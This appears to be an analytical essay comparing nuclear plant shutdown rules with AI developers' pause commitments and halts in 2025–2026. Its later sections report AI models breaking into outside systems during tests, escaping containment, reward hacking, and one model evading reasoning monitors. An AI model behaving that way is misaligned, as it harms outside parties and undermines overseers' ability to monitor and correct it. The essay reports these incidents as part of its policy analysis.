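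The industry has also tried to extend the deadline itself. The task force's 2021 draft would have given a company 24 hours instead of one to begin a shutdown, if the fault was unplanned and the company had assessed and managed the risk. The group argued, reasonably, that most of the equipment is on standby, so its failure doesn't disturb a running reactor, and that people make more mistakes when they have to hurry. The NRC had already relaxed the clause in 1980, when it replaced a one-hour deadline for stopping the most common type of reactor with one hour to prepare and six more to stop.

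By November 2024, the draft proposed an ordinary delay of six hours, or 24 hours if the risk was acceptable. According to Honcharik (2024), *Summary of November 13, 2024, Public Meeting with the TSTF*, the industry now wanted to accept an added probability of core damage of up to 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit in earlier drafts. A fault that added that much risk in 24 hours would add about a 1 in 270 chance of core damage if it lasted a year. The NRC's staff asked the industry to explain why the longer delay was safe, and to consider a separate cap on momentary risk so that the worst failures would still lead to a shutdown. The staff made no decision at the meeting.

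By then, the industry had spent three and a half years trying to change one clause. Anthropic published a scaling policy, rewrote it and removed the duty to pause in less time. A slow process can preserve a bad rule, and one hour may well be too short. But the nuclear companies had to persuade someone who didn't share their interest in the change.

### Asleep at Peach Bottom

Technical specifications work best for equipment such as pumps, which either meets a standard or doesn't. On 24 March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received a report that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already shut down for refuelling, and the order prevented it from restarting.

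For at least five months, one or more control room staff had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties, especially between 11 pm and 7 am. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) states that shift supervisors and higher managers either knew about this and condoned it or should have known and stopped it. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) adds that operators sometimes left the control room area unattended or played video games.

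Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director, had signed the shutdown order. He based it on the conduct of Philadelphia Electric and its staff, not on a pressure reading or a broken pump. He reasoned that the company knew or should have known that its staff were unwilling or unable to follow the rules, and had failed to correct this (quoted at length in Lochbaum, 2018, *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*). The NRC therefore lacked "reasonable assurance" that the plant would protect the public, and Stello judged its continued operation an immediate threat. No published rule specified how many operators had to be found asleep before the NRC would close the plant.

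GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) counted eight earlier notices of violation against Peach Bottom between 1970 and 1987, for which the company had paid $485,000 in penalties. The notices and penalties had evidently not changed much.

In August 1988 the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, the largest in its history. It also proposed to fine 33 current and former operators between $500 and $1,000 each, the first such penalties on individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. By April 1989 the closure had cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million in modifications, replacement electricity and its share of the fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The whole fine would have been about half of 1% of that. In the terms used for Larkfield, nearly all of R, the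 loss from breaking the rules, came from having to stop.

### What ended the closure

The order required Philadelphia Electric to produce a detailed plan for complying with the NRC's rules before asking to restart. The company tried several times to win approval. By March 1989 it had replaced managers at every level from shift manager to chief executive, hiring about half of the new ones from outside the company, according to a memorandum filed with Stello's paper. It had also begun promoting people for performance instead of seniority and had replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones.

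The commissioners voted 3–0 in April 1989 to let the plant restart, with one commissioner abroad and another abstaining because he had once served on Philadelphia Electric's board. All 39 control room operators had been retrained, and 24 of them had been there at the time of the shutdown. One commissioner, who had visited the plant a few weeks earlier, worried that four of the six new shift managers were due to move to other jobs within ten months. Unit 2 remained shut until 22 May 1989 and Unit 3 until 11 December, more than two and a half years after the shutdown order.

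GAO's 1989 review, published the month after the vote, found that the NRC had no criteria for what a company or the agency itself must do before a plant restarted. GAO still thought the NRC's actions looked reasonable. The agency had approved the company's plan, carried out several inspections, obtained independent reviews and, together with the company, held nine meetings for public comment. The restart process was serious, but the NRC had to devise it along the way, so Philadelphia Electric couldn't tell in advance how much it would have to do before restarting.

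Twenty years later, the NRC treated a similar problem very differently. In 2007 it learned that armed guards at Peach Bottom were sleeping in the room where they waited to respond to intruders. It did not fine the owner or order a shutdown, but gave the plant a "White" finding, a fairly mild mark against its record. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, considers the two responses inconsistent. He has a point, since managers knew about the sleeping in both cases. But the guards weren't operating the reactor, and the NRC concluded that the plant's other security measures had still protected the public. Without a written standard, it is hard to tell whether the agency was treating different risks differently or had become more lenient.

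### The industry's own inspectors

The power companies also police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO sends teams to inspect and grade its members' plants, and keeps most of its findings private. It can't close a plant, but it has influence because executives fear looking bad in front of their peers and know that an accident at one plant could ruin the business for everyone.

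In January 1988, when Peach Bottom was already shut down, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to Philadelphia Electric that the operators' conduct was an embarrassment to the industry and the country. He put much of the blame on the company's senior management. The company's chairman and president both left that year, before the plant restarted, so INPO's criticism seems to have contributed to their departures.

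However, INPO had been inspecting Peach Bottom for years, and the reactors kept running until the NRC closed the plant. INPO's reports on the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts cited many "long-standing" management problems, according to GAO's 1987 review, but the company had largely failed to correct them by the time it shut the plant down itself in April 1986. Peer pressure worked much better on executives after the government had closed their plant. This somewhat supports the legitimization criticism of self-policing, although INPO may well have prevented problems elsewhere that never became public.

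### Was Peach Bottom the first?

The NRC had ordered running reactors to shut down before Peach Bottom, although some press reports in 1987 called that order the first of its kind. In March 1979, two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, the agency ordered five reactors at four sites to shut down: Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and two at Surry in Virginia. Engineers had found a mistake in the calculations of how well the plants' pipes would withstand an earthquake. A computer program had combined some of the forces in a way that let them cancel out, so the pipes might have been weaker than the companies thought.

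Peach Bottom has a better claim to be the first plant that the NRC closed because of how its staff behaved. A regulator can identify an arithmetical error and the company can fix it, but at Peach Bottom the NRC had to make a much broader judgment about whether it could trust Philadelphia Electric.

According to GAO's 1987 review, the NRC had shut down five operating plants in the previous 25 years. That period must include some years under its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, since the NRC opened only in 1975. The four sites from 1979 and Peach Bottom would make five, though GAO may have counted differently. Such orders were very rare in a country with 107 operating reactors by 1987.

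The number of orders understates the NRC's power, because the agency usually talks to a company first. If the company won't act, the NRC can issue a "show cause" order, which requires the company to explain why its plant should stay open. An NRC official told GAO that companies had shut plants down at that stage without waiting for a shutdown order.

### Five plants that kept running

GAO examined five plants with long records of safety problems: Davis-Besse, Rancho Seco, Pilgrim, Brunswick, and Browns Ferry. The NRC hadn't sent a show cause order to any of them. In four cases, the company shut the plant down itself after a serious incident or after deciding that conditions were unsafe.

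In 1979, the NRC recommended that the company running the Davis-Besse plant install a third backup pump to supply cooling water to the steam generator. The agency gave the company time to study alternatives, and in 1984 the company agreed to install the pump by late 1985. In June 1985, before the pump was installed, a series of equipment failures and operator errors cut off both the main and backup water supplies. The NRC then kept the plant shut until December 1986 and admitted to Congress that it had waited too long to insist on the pump.

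At Rancho Seco, the manufacturer warned in 1980 that a single failure could cut power to an important control system. This happened in December 1985, and the resulting drop in temperature and pressure could have helped cracks form in the reactor vessel. Most of the improvements that NRC staff had recommended around 1979 came only after the incident.

In May 1986, a House subcommittee asked the five NRC commissioners what would count as an "undue risk", the legal ground for closing a plant. James Asselstine thought the agency should have closed Davis-Besse before the pumps failed. Lando Zech knew of no incident at any plant in 1985 that had posed an undue risk. Frederick Bernthal didn't think the NRC should close a plant before it began to have a series of failures. The chairman, Nunzio Palladino, said no undue risk existed, because plants had the equipment, trained staff and procedures to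 cope with many kinds of incident. Thomas Roberts gave no answer. Less than a year later, the agency decided that sleeping operators were an immediate threat.

GAO recommended that the NRC write guidelines on the kinds of problem that could lead to a closure, so that companies would have some warning. The NRC's director of research replied that the agency couldn't produce a "cookbook", because plants differed too much and each licence already contained specific criteria. He was right that no formula could account for every combination of faults, but the licence criteria didn't cover a badly managed company that kept breaking rules and paying fines. Between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, the NRC found 12,170 violations at American plants and issued 16 enforcement orders of all kinds.

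### Seven weeks at Davis-Besse

By 2001, some plants had found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. That August, the NRC asked the companies with the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which then ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant stopped for refuelling in the spring. The NRC's staff drafted an order requiring the plant to shut down by 31 December, but the agency never issued it. Instead, it accepted FirstEnergy's offer to shut down on 16 February 2002.

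In March, workers found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the reactor's steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, which was not designed for that purpose, was still holding in the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing cooling water. The plant stayed shut for two years.

When the NRC's staff agreed to the delay, they were worried about cracked nozzles and didn't know about the hole. They thought a few more weeks would add little risk, especially as FirstEnergy had promised extra precautions, and the company had given them misleading information about its earlier inspections. But the agency's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision. The NRC's chairman disputed this.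 The delay caused no accident, but luck had a lot to do with that, since the staff had estimated the risk without knowing the condition of the lid.

Davis-Besse's technical specifications covered this danger too. They allowed no leakage through the metal that contained the cooling water, so a known leak there would have set a deadline for shutting down. The lid had probably been leaking for years, but nobody had established that it was. Pause advocates raised the same problem about AI in 2023, objecting that development continues by default until a test finds the danger. The NRC could have made up for the written limit's weakness by ordering the plant to shut down and inspect the lid. It had the authority, a draft order and good reason to be suspicious, but it negotiated instead.

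### What counts as unacceptable now

The NRC has since done part of what GAO asked. It rates inspection findings and performance measurements Green, White, Yellow or Red, from least to most serious, and uses these ratings to sort plants into five columns. Under the manual the NRC (2026) issued in May, a plant with only Green ratings is in Column 1 and gets ordinary inspections. White ratings usually move it to Column 2. One Yellow puts it in Column 3, and one Red or several Yellows put it in Column 4. A company with a plant in Column 4 should hire outsiders to assess its safety culture and normally has to explain itself to the commissioners within six months.

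Column 5 is for unacceptable performance. The NRC has long held that a plant in this column may not operate and needs the agency's permission to restart. This looks like a pause trigger that the NRC has written for itself as well as for the companies. But the trigger is the NRC's decision that it no longer has confidence in the company's ability to run the plant safely, not a set number of Reds. Stello made a similar judgment in 1987. The columns give companies much clearer warning than Philadelphia Electric had, but they leave the final decision to the NRC's discretion.

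Companies also have a reason to report their own problems, because under the manual a White finding that the company itself identified doesn't move its plant out of Column 1. NRC officials can depart from the prescribed responses, but senior managers review each departure.

These rules may change. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to modernise its regulations, and in September 2026 the agency proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the changes would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. The NRC wants to remove outdated requirements and take more account of calculated risk, which is also what the industry wants for the one-hour clause. The government can relax the limits for every power company at once, even though no company can rewrite its own limits alone.

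In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) that month, lawmakers counted 27 rule changes under way and questioned whether the NRC had adequately examined their combined effect on safety. They gave the agency 15 days to list every requirement it had changed or expected to change, and to justify the changes already made.

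## Have AI developers stopped when their own conditions were met?

Between May 2025 and early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed about a dozen halts and restricted releases. A pause trigger plausibly accounts for one of them, OpenAI's partial halt on a model called Astra in August 2026. The others look ad hoc, and some lasted longer than the Astra halt. When a nuclear reactor's containment sprays fail, its licence sets a deadline for the company to act, and an NRC inspector can check afterwards whether the company met it. AI developers have no such deadlines, and usually only the developer knows exactly what it stopped and for how long.

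### Thresholds that led to safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, the first time it had used them. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. Under its policy at the time, that was enough to require the stricter safeguards, even though Anthropic hadn't established that the model could do this. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic didn't have to withhold the model.

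OpenAI had a similar experience at its High level. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, it described the extra testing and security it was preparing, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, though critics disputed whether it had followed its own framework.

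Like the version of Larkfield that finishes its security work early, neither company had to show whether it would stop without the safeguards.

In April 2026, Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. This presumably cost it some sales. But Anthropic had removed the duty to pause from its policy two months earlier, so no pause trigger required the restriction. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by August it was offering customers Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against hacking, while some partners had access to Claude Mythos 5, which didn't.

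### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, but Astra wasn't involved.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon opened a more restricted route for running code, then decided case by case what else could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). RL is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. OpenAI used the two weeks to better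 isolate its training systems and extend its monitoring.

OpenAI began the RL pause because of an incident, whereas the framework's Critical clause depends on a model's abilities, so the pause was ad hoc. It covered some of Astra's training but was separate from the halt that followed Astra's test results. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the RL pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

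### Astra from 7 August to 3 September

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and announced this the next day. It introduced stricter security controls and paused only the internal activity involving Astra that didn't yet meet them.

On 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing was running under the new controls, but OpenAI said a significant number of other workloads still had to move to more secure systems. It was moving safety research first. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale.

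That run was for versions of Astra after the one OpenAI was about to release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to 刘 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese business news site Yicai, in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It had called the run "planned" ten days earlier, so it isn't clear whether the run had started before the hold or was only scheduled. The hold would count as stopping work in either case.

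In a post on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and said the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It had begun to suspect that Astra was Critical 25 days earlier. In tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and worked out how to exploit them. The release began on 3 September, with the most advanced cybersecurity functions limited at first to a small group of testers.

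### How much of the Critical clause did OpenAI carry out?

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as something the framework required, and OpenAI presented its new controls as a response to the framework's Critical threshold. This is the best example so far of a scaling policy stopping work at the company that wrote it. OpenAI also acted before it had to, since the clause covers a model that has reached Critical, and a company looking for a way out could have continued until it was sure the model had reached that threshold.

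The clause called for OpenAI to "halt further development", but OpenAI halted only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. OpenAI could reply that Astra was only a suspected Critical model in August, so a full halt wasn't yet required. By the time it confirmed the designation, it had also decided that the safeguards were sufficient. On this reading, OpenAI complied with the clause, but only because Astra met the conditions for starting and ending the halt on the same day.

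The exit condition was also unfinished, because the framework didn't specify the Critical safeguards. OpenAI's post of 1 September comes closest to specifying them. Astra's safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing attacks on well-defended systems, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took without being asked. OpenAI described this standard, classified the model and concluded that it passed, all in the same post. Philadelphia Electric also had to learn along the way what restarting Peach Bottom would require, but the NRC decided when the company had done enough.

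OpenAI published some evidence for its conclusion. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That left about one request in twelve for OpenAI's other filters to catch. In a test that tempted models to attack the systems around them instead of doing their assigned task, Sol tried 56% of the time and Astra never did.

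Other results were less reassuring. One of OpenAI's safeguards was monitoring the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed this on the day of the release. The company said it took the trend seriously and pointed out that Astra was also less likely than Sol to break safety rules. A stricter judge might have wanted better monitoring before release.

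Whether the threshold bound OpenAI depends on what the company would have done without it. OpenAI had just had an embarrassing security failure and would surely have tightened its controls anyway. In August it said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident, Astra's test results and rapid progress in its research. In September it described the long hold on its largest run alongside the Hugging Face pause and didn't attribute the hold to the Critical clause. The threshold probably delayed some work on Astra for at least eleven days, which is enough to say it partly bound OpenAI. The hold on the largest run lasted longer but is much harder to attribute to the framework.

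Altman's explanation sounded more like an ad hoc halt. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety. A company can decide at any time whether it feels that way, without consulting a threshold.

### OpenAI decides to rewrite the framework

In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra got there first. On 18 August, while much of the work on Astra was still paused, the company announced that it would change the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release. (Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.)

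OpenAI had good reason to rewrite its framework. It hadn't designated the models that broke into Hugging Face as Critical, so the framework's only provision for halting development didn't apply to the most serious incident the company had reported. Axios also noted that most of the document dated from 2023, when nobody had built models like these. But a company that revises a rule just as the rule starts to constrain it invites the suspicion that Schelling described, even if its reasons are sound. OpenAI then designated and released its first Critical model under a framework it had already decided to change.

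In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company doesn't appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December, so nobody outside it can know yet whether the next version will include a duty to halt.

It was also unclear who inside OpenAI was applying its existing policy. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Several senior safety staff had left by mid-August, including the head of safety systems.

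Outsiders had mixed reactions to the August pauses. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw them as a positive sign and argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable standard, not waiting for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called OpenAI's effort legitimate and thought more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, OpenAI paused partly because it feared losing staff, whereas defenders of scaling policies expect a written promise to make a developer pause.

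More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to the letter.

The sceptics 刘 quotes asked how anyone outside OpenAI could check that it had finished its security work. One wondered whether safety pauses would become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. There's no evidence that this happened with Astra, but an outsider would struggle to tell a real safety pause from an excuse.

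### The second OpenAI pause

In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) traces the decision to an incident on 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

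On 28 September OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company worried about what it might do without authorisation. Saachi Jain, by then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI could have justified both decisions under its framework, which required a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk during development. An escape from a restricted system would be good evidence that the safeguards were falling short. But both decisions are best classed as ad hoc halts, because OpenAI publicly cited only the incident and its own judgement of the new model, and its condition for resuming was its own confidence.

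The delayed release is still fairly strong evidence of restraint. OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, which would have been a natural place to launch a new model.

### Anthropic's halts before the autumn

Anthropic's halts in 2026 all came after its scaling policy had stopped requiring them, or shortly before it did. In February it discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to get rewards without doing its tasks properly, then resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

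In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its main RL environments, the sets of tasks and scoring rules it uses in training, for about a month. It had been producing new environments faster than it could check them, and it had found that some training runs were accidentally rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning, which might teach the model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and readmitted those only after fixing them. The freeze applied to the environments, not to training as a whole.

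Anthropic moved about 150 engineers from its products to a separate security campaign that spring, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic had no written condition for starting these halts, though its conditions for ending them were quite definite. OpenAI had a written condition for halting Astra but no finished standard for ending the halt.

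After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal tests. It also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a system to block unauthorised actions during training. By 31 August most of its RL had resumed, though some environments were still waiting for manual review. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this more broadly as a pause in training unreleased models.

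Anthropic hadn't always emphasised these pauses. On 14 August, it said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had just published. Its higher-risk environments were probably on hold at the time. That is consistent with its statement, since pausing some environments doesn't mean pausing a whole model, but anyone following the news in mid-August would have thought that only OpenAI had stopped anything.

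### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer halt. The company had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had, so it delayed pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

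Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it improved the filters that block dangerous requests. It had separately limited its own staff's use of a new model while it continued testing. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on both measures but presents them and the training delay as a single six-week delay to one model. The three measures were separate, and only the training delay had a minimum length.

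No written rule required any of Anthropic's pauses, since its policy now left pausing to the company's discretion. Anthropic paused releases of its more capable models because it thought its safeguards were too weak for them. Earlier versions of the policy had demanded something very close to this, and in 2025 the pause might well have been mandatory.

Amodei's announcement also included a commitment that resembles a pause trigger. For 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company wrote the condition in advance and named what it would stop doing. The only condition for resuming is that the 14 days have passed. Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier, and it calls the arrangement an experiment, so it could easily avoid or end the commitment.

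| Halt | What stopped | Rule requiring it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | General release of Mythos Preview | No pause trigger | Not specified |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Changes to RL environments, for about a month | None cited | Checking and recertifying the environments |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | RL on models intended for release, for two weeks | None; it followed an incident | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
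| OpenAI, from 7 August 2026 | Work on Astra without the new security controls | The framework's Critical threshold | Moving the work to secure systems |
| OpenAI, until 28 August 2026 | Its largest RL run | Unclear | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk RL environments, for several weeks | None cited | Automatic blocking, and manual review for some |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most advanced models; release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None cited | OpenAI's confidence in its safeguards |
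| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | General release of new frontier models | None | Better filters against misuse |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | None | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less is known about what the other large developers did. Meta disclosed an incident of its own in August, in which a model under development got into another organisation's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a report posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. The report describes OpenAI's halt on Astra, but it isn't known whether Meta stopped anything.

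In September, the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI publicly supported Amodei's call to slow the industry down, according to the blogger Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Supporting a slower pace for everyone doesn't commit a company to stopping any particular work.

These companies have not publicised a halt, but that is weak evidence that none happened. Anthropic was still explaining its April freeze to the public at the end of August. A developer might also pause a training run for a week and see no reason to mention it.

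### What did the pauses cost, and what did they achieve?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the industry must slow AI development, but calls stopping it altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He describes Anthropic's six-week delay as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of its lead.

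Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend, so the delay may not explain the rise. But if investors do reward visible caution, the gain from carrying on (G) is smaller than it looks. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, which is harder to do for show.

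OpenAI had a weaker commercial position when it paused. Its revenue had grown to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. Its new monitoring system added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure for the pauses alone.

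Estimates of what Anthropic's delay achieved are much less impressive. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, calculated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Even so, each week of delay would postpone those capabilities by half a day or less. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models during the delay, so they'll have better techniques when pretraining starts.

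The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over more and more AI research, the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They point out that researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is usually only slightly worse.

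These figures all depend on one model of a process that hasn't happened yet, and Lifland's group would like a much longer pause. The figures also leave out how Anthropic uses the time. If it spends six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. Amodei and the forecasters can both be right, because six weeks can hurt a company in a close race and still barely change when the whole industry builds something dangerous. The mathematician Olle Häggström cares mostly about the effect on the industry, and in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

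The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than Amodei suggests. Under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter called Archimedes asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. That may be true, but only someone with access to Anthropic's original schedule could settle the question. The delay counts as binding only if pretraining would otherwise have started in November, and the main evidence for that is Amodei's word.

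Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune in September that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. OpenAI's Critical threshold was supposed to make its halt predictable, and it gave outsiders something to compare the company's behaviour with. Anthropic postponed a training run in November, which nobody could have predicted from its policy.

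Verification may be improving faster. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with what the company calls "employee-like access". They should be able to find out whether staff leave a new model alone for 14 days, if Anthropic lets them look and publish what they find.

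## Why did Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause?

Anthropic says it withdrew its 2023 promise to pause because a developer that stops alone loses its influence to less careful ones. The company disclosed no halt under the promise, yet it paused several kinds of work within months of withdrawing it. Some of its fiercest critics agree that keeping the promise would have been a mistake, but they object that Anthropic let people rely on it for more than two years.

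### What changed on 24 February 2026

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also turned the strictest of those safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

In an assessment on the blog of the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund describe this as a change in Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could relax them if a rival didn't do the same. It now begins with weaker requirements and will adopt the strict ones only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

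| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | No training or release | Anthropic publishes its reasons if it goes ahead |
| Protection against theft by states | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation to the industry |
| A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has dealt with the risk of misaligned behaviour | No separate threshold |
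| A careless rival | Anthropic may relax its safeguards | Anthropic needn't adopt the strict safeguards to begin with |
| Amendments | Board, after consulting the Trust | The same |

Anthropic gave up a duty that would have applied to later, more dangerous models, but it didn't lower any protection it already had. It promised to keep its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and it added a category for sabotage, such as a model tampering with the training of its successors.

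### Goals, reports and reviewers

Anthropic has replaced the duty to pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment, misuse safeguards and policy. It calls these public goals, not hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. By April, Anthropic had met two of the goals. One required it only to launch some ambitious security research projects, not to finish them, and the company then set more detailed goals for the projects.

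Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk, and in it Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify the dangers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the Trust must approve it too. Anthropic can report that the risk is high and carry on regardless. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would cause nearly as much alarm as a pause.

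Outside review is compulsory only if the model can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one, and Anthropic has also cut so much from the public report that an outside researcher couldn't judge the risk. If Anthropic publishes nearly everything, it doesn't need a reviewer, however capable the model. When review is required, the reviewer sees an almost complete version of the report and can publish criticism, but can't stop anything. Version 3.2, in April, went a little further by letting the Trust request a review and approve the choice of reviewer.

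### When would Anthropic still delay?

An appendix to version 3.0 describes two situations in which Anthropic will delay development and release. Both involve models capable enough to double the pace of AI progress.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then halt until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But this duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival could end the halt by catching up, even if the model were as dangerous as before.

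In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument. Anthropic must then match their safety or wait until it does. (If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.)

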